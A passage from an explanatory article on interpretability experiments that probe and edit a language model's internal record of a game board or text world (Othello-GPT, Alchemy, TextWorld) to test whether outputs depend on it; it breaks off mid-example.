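# Editing a language model's internal world state to test whether its outputs follow consequences

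## How a model's picture of the world can be read and changed

Editing a language model's internal world state is an experimental method in interpretability research, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs. A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Some texts describe a situation that changes as the text goes on, such as a board game or a beaker to which chemicals are added one after another. Some models that process such texts contain an internal record of the current situation. In an editing experiment, researchers locate that record, overwrite part of it while the model is running, and check whether the output changes to fit the altered situation. They leave the input text and the model's weights (the numbers that fix how it computes) unchanged, so any change in the output must come from the edit.

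The method grew out of a dispute about what language models learn. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes two possibilities. A model might memorise surface statistics, a long list of correlations between words, or it might rely on an internal representation of the process that produces the text. Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, illustrates the test with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their moves in the board game Othello, and after a while it calls out legal moves of its own. The friends find two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current board. One friend moves some seeds, and the crow then announces a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Finding the seeds corresponds to reading a model's state, and moving them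 corresponds to editing it.

### From a list of moves to a grid of numbers

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that we can infer little from this objective about how a model meets it.

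Othello is a convenient example because its rules are short. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Four discs fill the centre at the start, which leaves 60 squares to play on. Othello-GPT, the model that Li and colleagues built, therefore has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one per square. It never receives the rules or a picture of the board.

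Suppose an Othello game opens E3, D3, C4, with Black moving first. Black then has discs on C4, D4, E3, E4 and E5, and White has discs on D3 and D5. White moves next and may play B3, B5, F3 or F5. The model receives the three moves as tokens, and a good prediction spreads the probability over those four squares. The tokens don't include the current colour of D4, which is black after changing colour twice.

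Othello-GPT is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It works through a stack of eight layers and keeps a separate vector of 512 numbers at each position, with one position for each token. An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer and one position. After three moves there are three positions and eight layers, hence a grid of 24 activations. The running vector at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as

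h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)
hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position on its own. In a model like this one, attention can look back along the text but never forward, so the position for C4 can draw on E3 and D3, and the prediction of White's move comes out of the last layer at the C4 position.

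Because layers add to the stream, the vector at any depth is the original token's vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Whatever an early layer adds about D5 stays in the sum for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it. Researchers can therefore look for a record of the board in this vector and change it there.

### Reading the state with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact about the world from a model's activations. To build one for Othello, they run the trained model on many games and save the activation at a chosen layer after each move. They pair each activation with the true board, which an ordinary Othello program supplies. Keeping the model frozen, they then train the probe to predict whether each square is empty, black or white, and test it on games it has not seen.

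A linear probe has the form p(x) = softmax(Wx). It computes one weighted sum of the numbers in the activation x for each possible answer, and softmax turns these sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe, which has the form p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), adds a step before the final weighted sums, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This step lets the probe detect facts that depend on combinations of features and that no single weighted sum would reveal.

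The moves of an Othello game fix the board completely, so a powerful enough probe might work out some of the board itself from activations that held only the moves. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the usual precautions. Researchers can train the same probe on a network with random weights and see how much worse it does. They can also train the probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. Linear probes tend to do better than nonlinear ones when judged by this difference. A linear probe's failure does not prove that the information is missing, because the model may store it in some other form, or the researcher, who has to decide in advance which property to look for, may have picked the wrong one.

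A probe that passes all these checks still shows only that the information is present. Belinkov notes that the probe is trained separately from the model, and that its score does not take into account the task the model was built for. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give a simple example of information that is present but unused. One part of an activation holds a perfect record of the world, but all later computation uses only the other part. A probe would always find the record, yet erasing it would not change the model's output. Barez and colleagues add that real networks may also contain unused information left over from earlier processing. Testing whether the model uses the information therefore requires an intervention.

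### Three kinds of edit

An edit is a deliberate change to a model's activations during a run. Suppose a researcher wants Othello-GPT to continue the game E3, D3, C4 as though D5 held a black disc instead of a white one. On that altered board, White's legal moves are B5, D6, F3 and F5. B3 is no longer legal, because it needed the white disc on D5 to trap C4. D6 becomes legal, because D4 and D5 are now both black and lie between D6 and the white disc on D3. No legal game reaches this position, since those three moves can be played in only one order, which leaves D5 white. Correct answers for the altered board therefore cannot come from a memorized position in the legal games in the model's training data.

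The simplest edit adds a direction:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the activation, v is a vector that stands for the wanted fact, and α sets how far to push x along v. One candidate for v is the row of a linear probe's W that scores the wanted answer. Another is the average activation over texts where the fact holds minus the average over texts where it does not. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) edits Othello-GPT by addition at every layer. It labels discs relative to the player to move, so with White to move, turning D5 black means pushing towards "opponent's disc on D5".

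The same formula can also remove information if α is set to −(x·v)/‖v‖², which subtracts the part of x that lies along v. If the output then gets worse, the model was probably using that information. An unchanged output is weak evidence that the model wasn't using it, because the model may also hold the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues caution.

A nonlinear probe has no single direction to add, so Li and colleagues use gradient descent. Training a probe means adjusting the probe's weights, with the activations fixed, to lower a loss L that measures how far its reading is from the true board. The edit turns this around. It holds the probe fixed and adjusts the activation to lower the loss against the wanted board B′:

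x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

In this formula α is a step size, and the researcher repeats the step until the probe classifies D5 as holding a black disc. One such change in the middle of the network is unlikely to be enough, because attention at the next layer brings in information from earlier positions, which still encode the real game, and this can partly undo the edit. Li and colleagues therefore edit the last position at a chosen starting layer and again at every layer above it. This procedure guarantees only that the probe's output matches B′. The experiment tests whether the rest of the network also responds as if the board were B′.

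Activation patching can do without a probe. It replaces an activation with one recorded from a run on a different input:

x′ = x(source)

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate the method with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second, replaces one of its activations with the saved one from the same place, and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the patched activation carried information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this at each layer and position shows where that information is located.

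Patching inserts numbers that the model itself produced, which is an advantage, but it also carries over every difference between the two runs. In the Othello example, the game E3, D3, C5 also ends with a black disc on D5, but Black's last disc is on C5 instead of C4. Patching the whole activation would transfer both differences. To narrow the patch, researchers can swap only the part of the activation that lies along a probe's directions.

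Copying activations from a normal run into a run on a corrupted text tests whether they are enough to restore the normal output, while copying from the corrupted run into the normal one tests whether the normal output needs the activations that were replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests can disagree. If either of two components could produce the normal output alone, corrupting just one of them has no effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it plays no part.

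All three kinds of edit need a baseline. The usual one is the null edit, which leaves the activations unchanged but still scores the output against the altered world. For Othello, Li and colleagues count the legal moves on the altered board, take that many of the model's most probable moves, and add up the wrong inclusions and the omissions. In the example, a flawless but unedited model would predict B3, B5, F3 and F5. The legal moves on the altered board are B5, D6, F3 and F5, so it would score two errors, for including B3 and leaving out D6. A perfect edit would reduce the count to zero. The baseline is needed because the two boards share three of their four legal moves, so a model that ignored the edit would still look mostly right.

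### What an edit could show

An experiment of this kind can address three questions, each more demanding than the last. The least demanding is whether the model represents a state at all. Li and colleagues (2025) require a simple function that correctly maps the model's activations to states of the world, and require that no equally simple function can read the same state from the raw input or the output. The condition on the input matters in Othello. A linear function of the moves can tell whether a square is occupied, since it only has to check whether the square's name has appeared. The colour of a disc is harder to determine because it depends on every capture since the disc was placed.

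Editing the represented state and comparing the output with that of a null edit directly tests whether the output depends on that state. The dependence can be partial. A state may determine one aspect of the output, such as which moves are legal, while other factors determine the rest.

The third and strongest question is whether the model chooses its output for what the output would bring about. F3 is legal for White because of the discs now on the board, so a model can work out that it is legal without computing the board after F3 or whether White would be better off. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of trying out actions in the head to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality for this purpose. The paper says it is contested whether language models have one. The 2025 criteria for a world model deliberately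 leave out the effects of actions. So an edit to D5 that makes the model drop B3 and take up D6 would be good evidence on the second question but would leave the third open.

Researchers disagree about which level of this scale the evidence supports. On one view, Othello-GPT builds a representation of the board from the moves and then derives its prediction from that representation. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both defend a version of this view, though neither group thinks it explains everything the model does.

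Others think the model uses a patchwork of local rules, each tying a few moves or squares to an output, with no single internal board that every prediction depends on. This view is subtler than the claim that language models merely count which words follow which. It can also be partly right if, as Beckmann and Queloz argue, shallow rules and richer mechanisms coexist in the same model.

The remaining view accepts that a model may keep an accurate state and use it, but denies that this amounts to choosing by consequences. Wu (2026) makes a related point about a different ability in *Map Users and Mapmakers*. Someone who can find every route on a map may still be unable to map a new town, so proof of the first skill is not proof of the second. If every edit to the board worked perfectly, that would count against the patchwork view but not against the remaining view, which objects to what people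 infer from a successful edit.

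## The case that predictions run through a represented board

If Othello-GPT derives its predictions from a represented board, then when a researcher changes one disc in that representation, the model should stop predicting every move that depended on the old disc, start predicting every move that the new one allows, and leave its other predictions unchanged. Othello suits this test because an ordinary program can list the legal moves on any board, including boards that no game could produce.

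### A model trained on random games

Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games in which both players chose legal moves at random. A new disc can trap opposing discs in any of eight directions, and a player with no legal move misses a turn. The player with more discs at the end wins, but random players don't try to win, so the games contain no strategy to learn. Since all legal moves are equally likely, the best possible prediction divides the probability evenly among them.

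The trained model comes close to this. On games outside its training data, its most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that the model gives to all illegal squares. This total stays low but grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

A model could in principle score this well by recalling games. Every Othello game opens with C5, D6, E3 or F4, so Li and colleagues tested for recall by generating another 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. A model trained on this skewed set still made an illegal top choice only 0.02% of the time, which it could not have done by looking up whole games from the first move. The result is weaker evidence that the model wasn't recalling shorter patterns,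 because stretches of play recur in games with different openings, and different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 games between human tournament players, but the evidence that it represents a board is weaker. Its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even the best nonlinear probe misread 9.4% of its squares, compared with 1.7% for the random-game version. Vafa and colleagues, cited by Cao and colleagues, found that the tournament version can predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board, a fault the random-game version does not have. The strong evidence for a represented board therefore concerns the model trained on random games, and the edits below were made to that model or close copies of it.

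### A board to check by hand

Othello starts with Black on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens with C5. This traps D5 between C5 and E5, so D5 turns black. White now has a single disc, on E4, and three legal replies:

- C4 traps D4 against E4.
- C6 traps D5 against E4, along a diagonal.
- E6 traps E5 against E4.

Suppose a researcher edits the model's record so that D5 is white again but leaves the text, the single move C5, unchanged. In the diagram, X is a black disc, O is a white disc and an asterisk marks a legal move for White.

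```
     Real board             Edited board
     3  4  5  6             3  4  5  6
 B   .  .  .  .         B   .  .  *  .
 C   .  *  X  *         C   .  *  X  .
 D   .  X  X  .         D   *  X  O  .
 E   .  O  X  *         E   .  O  X  *
 F   .  .  .  .         F   .  .  *  .
```

C6 is no longer legal, because D5, the disc it would have trapped, now belongs to White. Three other moves become legal, because D5 can now hold the far end of a line. B5 traps C5 against it, D3 traps D4, and F5 traps E5. C4 and E6 stay legal because both rely on E4. The legal moves have changed from C4, C6 and E6 to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5.

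As in the example of E3, D3, C4, no game can reach the edited board, so the model cannot have memorized it. A board with five discs is exactly one move into the game, and any first move leaves four black discs and one white. The edited board has three black and two white.

This example illustrates the logic and is not one of the published tests. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model partly relies on memorization for the first few moves of a game, since there are so few openings. Evidence that the model responds to edits has to come from trials on many boards.

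### The edit, step by step

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,000 such cases, each consisting of a partial game, a square and a new state for that square. Half of the altered boards can arise in legal play. The other half, like the edited board above, cannot, so the training data contains none of them.

In each case the researchers use gradient descent to edit the activations at the last position. They start at a chosen layer and repeat the edit at every later layer, because a disc edited at only one layer can revert at the next. They leave the activations at earlier positions unchanged, so in a long game the later layers still receive a lot of information about the real board.

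Starting the edit at layer 4 of 8 gave the best results on both halves of the benchmark. According to Li and colleagues, this is because the earliest layers have not yet formed a reliable board, and starting in the last layers leaves too little computation for a new board to affect the moves.

The score again counts wrong inclusions plus omissions. On the worked board, the edit leaves five legal moves. A flawless but unedited model would predict C4, C6 and E6, plus the two squares with the most leftover probability among those that were illegal before the edit. Depending on those two squares, it would score between two and six errors.

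On the reachable boards, the null edit averaged 2.68 errors and the real edit 0.12. On the unreachable boards, the averages were 2.59 and 0.06. The list of predictions is as long as the list of legal moves, so every wrong inclusion comes with an omission, and a board with any mistake has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 over 1,000 boards therefore means that at most about 60 boards had a mistake. For the unreachable boards, the limit is about 30. In at least 94% of cases, the model's top moves were exactly the legal moves of a board that its input text did not describe.

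If anything, the edits worked slightly better on the unreachable boards, which is evidence against memorization. If edits worked by nudging the model towards a game it remembered, they should fail on these boards, because no game leads to them.

Nanda and colleagues found a simpler edit with the same effect. It is more convincing than gradient descent on a nonlinear probe, which is powerful enough that it might push activations into some peculiar state that satisfies the probe and happens to shift the output too.

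### Mine, yours and empty

Li and colleagues had turned to nonlinear probes because linear ones worked poorly. A linear probe used to classify each square as black, white or empty was wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, only modestly better than the same probe applied to an untrained network. They concluded that the model's record of the board had no simple linear form.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's discs, and labelled squares without a disc "empty". With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, while a linear probe for black and white reached at most 75% in their tests.

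To see why the labels matter so much, write t = +1 when Black is to move and t = −1 when White is, and write r = +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and r = −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour is then

colour = t × r

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add up weighted quantities, and no weighted sum of t and r equals their product. On the worked board, D4 is "yours" while White is to move. If White replies with E6, which leaves D4 alone, D4 becomes "mine" because it is now Black's turn. Its colour has not changed, but its place in the model's record has. A probe that looks for one fixed direction meaning "black" meets a signal that reverses on every move, and the extra step in a nonlinear probe is enough to undo the reversal.

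The relative labels also fit how the model gathers information. Some of its attention heads, the units that carry information between positions, take information only from moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only from the opponent's moves. Since turns normally alternate, they can do this by attending to every second position. Information about empty squares, which depends only on which tokens have appeared, is available even earlier. A linear probe separates empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy immediately after the first attention step, up from 76.8% immediately before it.

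A probe's high accuracy can be misleading. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues for comparing any probe's score with a floor, the score a predictor could reach from more limited information. In Othello, a natural floor is the score from a list of who placed a disc where, ignoring captures. This list gets every empty square right, and every disc that has not changed colour. Discs that have just changed colour, such as D5, show whether a model has tracked more than the list contains.

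A linear record can be edited by adding a vector. On the worked board, turning D5 white means pushing towards "mine at D5". Nanda and colleagues used this method to change the owner of a disc in 1,000 test cases, and in further cases to erase a disc from the board, which Li and colleagues had not tried. Vector addition did at least as well as gradient descent both times, with 0.10 errors per board against 0.12 for changes of owner, and 0.02 against 0.11 for erasures. The objection about an over-powerful tool is much weaker here, because the vector comes from a probe that can only take weighted sums, and the model itself has to turn the altered record into a new set of moves.

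### Editing what the board is made from

If the model uses its record of the board to compute its moves, editing the quantities that feed into that record should also change the moves. Nanda and colleagues found one such quantity: at every step the model marks which discs the latest move captured, and a linear probe can read these marks too. For the worked board, the mark would fall on D5. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for D5 removes the signal to the rest of the network that the disc was captured. Without the capture, D5 would still be white, and the correct replies would be the same five as before.

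Across many games this edit cut the average from 1.686 errors to 0.486. The table sets it beside the direct edits.

| Edit | Errors with the null edit | Errors with the edit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disc changed, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 | 96% |
| One disc changed, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 | 98% |
| Disc changes owner, by vector addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.723 | 0.10 | 96% |
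| Disc erased, by vector addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 | 99% |
| "Flipped" mark subtracted (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.686 | 0.486 | 71% |

Removing the "flipped" mark clearly affects the moves, but it does not control them as fully as editing the disc does, plausibly because the mark is only one of several inputs to the network's record of the board. A program that tracked an Othello board would start from the previous position and apply one set of captures per move. An eight-layer network cannot make up to 60 updates in sequence, so it must assemble much of the board in parallel. Nanda and colleagues treat the mark as a hint about how it does this and do not claim to have the whole mechanism.

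Another test is to change the model's record of whose turn it is. Counting moves is not always enough to work out the turn, because the alternation breaks when a player has to pass. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a similar model on 5 million random games and found that a linear probe reads the player to move with over 99% accuracy. Baldwin then reversed the recorded turn by adding a vector after the first layer. The board record did not change immediately, but over the following layers the model rebuilt it to fit the new order of play, and the favoured moves changed with it. In one example the new moves were almost all correct, but two illegal squares received as much probability as the legal ones, and the probe showed that the rebuilt board also contained mistakes. This is roughly what one would expect if the turn helps to determine the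 board and the board determines the moves.

Baldwin's most drastic edit replaced everything at once. A linear probe computes y = Wx, where x is the activation and y holds the scores for all 64 squares. Running this backwards with the pseudo-inverse of W, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none, gives an activation

x′ = W⁺y′

for any desired board y′. Baldwin took boards from other games, computed x′ for each, and overwrote all 512 numbers of the residual stream with the result. This discards whatever the activation contained that the board probe does not read. In about 28,000 trials the replacement worked best after layers 4 and 5, where the model still separated the legal from the illegal moves of the substituted board, though with some noise. If the model had mainly relied at that depth on some other summary of the moves, wiping the summary out should have left it with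 nothing to go on. Some of the original information does survive at earlier positions, and attention can bring it back, but it describes the wrong game and can only make the new board harder to follow.

Baldwin also reports an edit that had an unintended effect. In one position, changing A1 from white to black should not have affected the legal moves, but the probability of B4, a legal move, fell sharply. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlap, and the edit had also turned B2 black. The model's output fit the board that the probe now read from the activations rather than the one Baldwin intended, which is evidence that its predictions run through a represented board.

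### Maps of which squares matter

So far each edit has tested whether a known change produces the right moves. Li and colleagues also used edits to find out which squares a given prediction depends on. They pick a move, record its probability p₀, edit one square s, record the new probability pₛ, and compute

Sₛ = p₀ − pₛ.

Doing this for every square and colouring the board by the results gives what they call a latent saliency map. It marks the parts of the represented board that influenced an output, whereas an ordinary saliency map marks parts of the input.

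For a model that follows the rules exactly, such a map of the worked board should have two bright squares, D5 and E4, on a dim background. The move C6 starts with a probability of 1/3. If D5 changes to white, C6 has nothing to trap, and if E4 changes to black, there is no white piece to trap D5 against. Either edit takes the probability to zero, so both squares score 0.33. Changing C5, D4 or E5 leaves C6 legal but gives White more moves to choose from, so the probability of C6 falls to a quarter or a fifth, and these three squares score between 0.08 and 0.13.

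Li and colleagues found this pattern in the random-game model, where the squares that made a move legal almost always scored higher than the others. They remark that an experienced player could probably guess from the maps what the model had learned to do. In the tournament-game model, the squares needed for legality usually scored highly too, but so did many others, which makes sense for a model that has to predict which moves experts will choose.

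The maps can miss squares that support a move because they are made by changing one square at a time. A move is legal if it traps discs along at least one line, and each line needs an opposing disc next to the new one and a friendly disc at the far end. Editing one square works well for finding the conditions within a line, but poorly when a move captures along two lines. In the game E3, D3, C4, White's move F3 traps E3 against D3 and also traps E4 against D5. If an edit turns D5 black, F3 is still legal through D3, so D5 receives a low score although it supports one of the two captures. Similarly, when a move traps several discs in a row, only the nearest one shows up, because a disc further along that changes sides becomes the new end of the line.

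### Later models and later edits

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested the same model on 1,000 new cases with a different scoring rule, counting every square with a probability above 1% as a predicted move. Errors again fell close to zero, and they stayed there when the researchers changed several squares at once by adding several vectors. This result is less impressive than it sounds because they tried a range of strengths for every vector in each test case. It shows that some strength works on each board, but not that one setting works on all of them.

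Their main interest was in how the directions relate to one another. A linear probe for 64 squares with three states each has 192 directions, and nothing in its design connects the direction for "mine at D5" with the one for "mine at D4" or "yours at D5". A sceptic could say that this is a heap of 192 facts and hardly a board. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a probe that has one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state, and that scores a pair as

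score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

where B is a matrix computed from the activation. This probe needs little more than half as many parameters, and it still reads 99% of squares correctly. The vectors it learns for the squares are arranged somewhat like the board itself. For a typical square, about 60% of the nearest vectors belong to squares that touch it, far more than in control probes trained without the model's activations. Lee and colleagues are careful to say that they have found structure shared among the directions, and that the model may not compute with separate square and state vectors.

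Results from one trained network could be peculiar to that network. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained new networks from scratch, some on variants of Othello. One variant flips only the outermost two discs of a trapped line. Another deletes trapped discs and allows a move wherever the new disc would touch one of the player's own. For models trained on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant, Chawla and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe to each game and edited the represented board by vector addition. The edits worked, and nearly as well when the vector came from the other game's probe. The models evidently kept one format for the board and used it under both sets of rules.

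Another variant kept the rules of ordinary Othello but scrambled the tokens, so that the token for one square stood for another. A model trained on both versions had to learn two unrelated vocabularies for one game. Its internal records of the board for the two versions were the same up to a rotation. When the researchers ran an ordinary game and applied that rotation to the activations at almost any layer, the model gave nearly perfect predictions for the scrambled game. If the record were a by-product of which tokens tend to follow which, there would be little reason to expect matching records from two vocabularies in which no token has the same role.

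### Why a list of move correlations falls short

On the worked board, a model that holds only correlations between moves would have learned that the usual replies to C5 are C4, C6 and E6. The edit does not alter the text, so the model would look up the same three replies as before and score no better than the null edit.

A stronger explanation based on correlations also fails to account for the exact moves predicted. The vector for "mine at D5" comes from many games in which D5 belonged to the player to move, so adding it might push the model towards replies that are common in such games, without using a board. But this would give an average over games in which different moves are legal. Owning D5 makes B5 legal only if C5 holds an opposing disc and B5 is empty. It makes D3 legal only if D4 holds an opposing disc, and F5 only if E5 does. In other games where the player to move owns D5, those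 neighbouring squares may be empty or hold the player's own discs. Here, the edit changes D5 from a disc White could trap to one White can trap other discs against, which affects every line through it. To add exactly B5, D3 and F5, drop C6, and keep C4 and E6, the later layers have to combine the new value at D5 with the old values at C5, D4, E4 and E5, a combination that no training game contained at that point.

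In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that success in the experiments on unreachable boards, which are far from the training data, is hard to explain by memorized local correlations between moves.

The argument shows that the later layers use the states of several squares to produce the moves those states allow, but not how they do it. They might apply something like the general rule for trapping discs, or hundreds of narrow rules each based on a few squares, and the error counts would be the same.

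In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full position, which suggests that the model has another way to compute them. To check whether the board still mattered at this stage, they repeated their edits on 1,000 positions from after move 30. The errors fell from 1.988 with the null edit to 0.112 with their edits, so the model's final choice of moves followed the edited board even late in the game.

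## The same case made with objects in text worlds

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello moves, so results about it don't establish that a model trained on ordinary English keeps a similar record of the things a text describes. A year before the Othello experiments, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such a record in two pretrained language models and tried to edit it.

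The paper opens with an example in which a room has a chest that holds only a key, and then "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, although no sentence says so, and a continuation in which you take an apple out of it would not make sense. The paper was partly a reply to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

### Beakers, chests and keys

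The experiments use two small worlds. In Alchemy, seven beakers hold coloured liquids. Each text opens with a list in a fixed form ("the first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 3 red") and continues with human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix. Following the instructions takes some arithmetic and knowledge of colours. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) gives an example with three beakers that hold 1 green, 2 red and 3 red. After "Pour the last red beaker into beaker 1. Mix", beaker 1 holds 4 brown, beaker 2 still holds 2 red and beaker 3 is empty.

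TextWorld is a program that generates text adventure games. The player types commands such as "open chest", and the game describes what happens. Li, Nye and Andreas kept the layout of the rooms fixed and varied the objects. Three automatic players, one perfect and two partly random, produced 4,000 transcripts in 79 worlds for training and 500 in nine other worlds for testing.

The two models, BART and T5, have 139 million and 220 million parameters, both tiny by current standards. Their developers had trained them on large collections of web pages, news and other text. Li, Nye and Andreas then trained them further (fine-tuning) to predict the next instruction in Alchemy or the next command and reply in TextWorld.

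Both models have an encoder, which reads the whole text and computes a vector for each token, and a decoder, which uses those vectors to write the continuation. The encoder's attention runs in both directions, whereas Othello-GPT's runs only backward. The vector for "red" in the opening list can therefore include information from an instruction that comes several sentences later.

### What a text leaves open

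Unlike an Othello transcript, a story usually leaves some facts open, so Li, Nye and Andreas borrow from dynamic semantics, the branch of linguistics that studies how each sentence changes what a listener knows. A situation is a complete description of a world, which makes every proposition, such as locked(door) or contains(chest, key), either true or false. An information state I is the set of all situations consistent with the text so far. The value I(φ) is true if the proposition φ holds in every situation in I, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise.

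Three facts can vary: whether the key is in the chest, whether the apple is in the chest, and whether someone has eaten the apple. They have eight combinations, or six if an eaten apple can't be in the chest. The sentence "The only thing in the chest is an old key" leaves two of these. In both, the key is in the chest and the apple isn't, but someone has eaten the apple in only one, so that fact remains unknown.

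In Alchemy, the opening list and the instructions determine everything, so the information state always contains exactly one situation. In TextWorld, the player may not have visited every room or opened every drawer. An experienced player might still guess what an unopened drawer holds, because the worlds resemble one another. Li, Nye and Andreas therefore trained a separate copy of BART to list the facts that follow from a transcript, and labelled a fact unknown when this copy was not confident that it was true or false.

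### What the probes recovered

For Alchemy, the researchers average the encoder's vectors over the words that introduce a beaker, which gives a single vector x. They also run each candidate answer, such as "the second beaker has 3 red", through the same encoder and average its vectors into e. The probe then picks the volume v and colour c with the highest score

score(v, c) = e(v, c) · (Wx + b)

where W and b are the only parts that training adjusts. A similar probe for TextWorld labels each proposition true, false or unknown.

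The table gives the share of complete information states that each method recovered without a mistake. It also gives the share of individual beakers or objects, and in TextWorld also pairs of objects, whose states were recovered correctly.

| Method | Alchemy, whole states | Alchemy, single beakers | TextWorld, whole states | TextWorld, single objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 14.3% | 75.5% | 53.8% | 96.9% |
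| Probe on BART | 7.6% | 75.0% | 48.7% | 95.2% |
| Probe on T5 without fine-tuning | 4.3% | 74.1% | 38.9% | 94.3% |
| Probe on a model without pretraining | 1.5% | 62.8% | 14.4% | 81.2% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 0.4% | 64.9% | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| Assume nothing has changed | 0.0% | 62.7% | 9.7% | 74.1% |
| Give the most common answer | 0.0% | 32.4% | 1.8% | 81.8% |

The whole-state figures are lower than the others mainly because one mistake makes the whole state count as wrong. If the probe read each of seven beakers correctly 75.5% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all seven right about 14% of the time, which matches the result for T5. Most of the advantage over the baselines comes from pretraining, since the probe read beakers almost as well from T5 without fine-tuning, which had never trained on Alchemy texts.

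However, the Alchemy scores are much weaker evidence than they seem. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, and Kim and Schuster found that 62.7% of the beakers in the test still had their original contents. Another 24.9% had started with some liquid and ended up empty, and an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" shows that the beaker is empty whatever it held before. The remaining 12.4% require a reader to combine the opening list with later instructions. The probe was right on only 3.1% of these, compared with 86.8% of the rest.

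The error analysis by Li, Nye and Andreas supports the same conclusion. With BART, the probe misread 13.3% of the beakers whose contents had not changed and 44.6% of those whose contents had. It answered "empty" in 63.2% of its errors. In a result more favourable to the models, a full decoder trained to write out the final state from BART's encoder vectors got 53.5% of Alchemy states entirely right, so the linear probe may miss a lot. But a decoder is powerful enough that it might work out part of the state itself.

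Kim and Schuster also criticise the TextWorld scores. Many of the facts hold in every game (the chest drawer, for example, is always in the bedroom), and they calculate that a baseline that ignores the text and gives the most common answer gets 88.5%. The probe's 96.9% is still better, though by less than the table suggests. The whole-state scores are harder to explain this way, because the most common answers match a complete TextWorld state only 1.8% of the time.

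Models as small as BART and T5 can track objects. Kim and Schuster devised a cleaner test, in which objects move between numbered boxes, and T5 learned non-trivial tracking after fine-tuning on it. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found the ability in models with under a billion parameters when the text was a natural story.

### Where the text stores the state

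Researchers have to know which vectors hold a state before they can edit it. For Alchemy, Li, Nye and Andreas trained a separate probe on each word of the opening list (scores in slides by Andreas, 2021). The probes predict a beaker's final contents best from the colour word in its own description, where they are right 74.3% and 67.9% of the time for the two models. At the colour word of the next beaker in the list, the scores drop to 34.5% and 32.9%, hardly better than always giving the most common answer. So the vector for "red" in "the second beaker has 3 red" holds information about what beaker 2 contains at the end of the text, and very little about beaker 3.

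In TextWorld, information about an object's state is much less confined to the words for that object. When the researchers tried to read the state of one object from the words for a different, randomly chosen object, accuracy with T5 fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%. An object's last mention is a slightly better source than its first (97.6% against 95.9%). Because the same information is available in so many places, replacing the vectors for "chest" might not be enough to change what the decoder outputs about the chest's contents.

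As with Othello, it takes an edit to test whether the model uses what the probes read.

### Emptying two beakers with one patch

The edit is a case of activation patching. Suppose, to keep the example short, that there are three beakers, which hold 2 green, 3 red and 1 blue. The researchers write two texts that share this opening list and differ only in the final instruction:

- Text A ends with "drain 2 from beaker 1", which empties beaker 1.
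- Text B ends with "drain 3 from beaker 2", which empties beaker 2.

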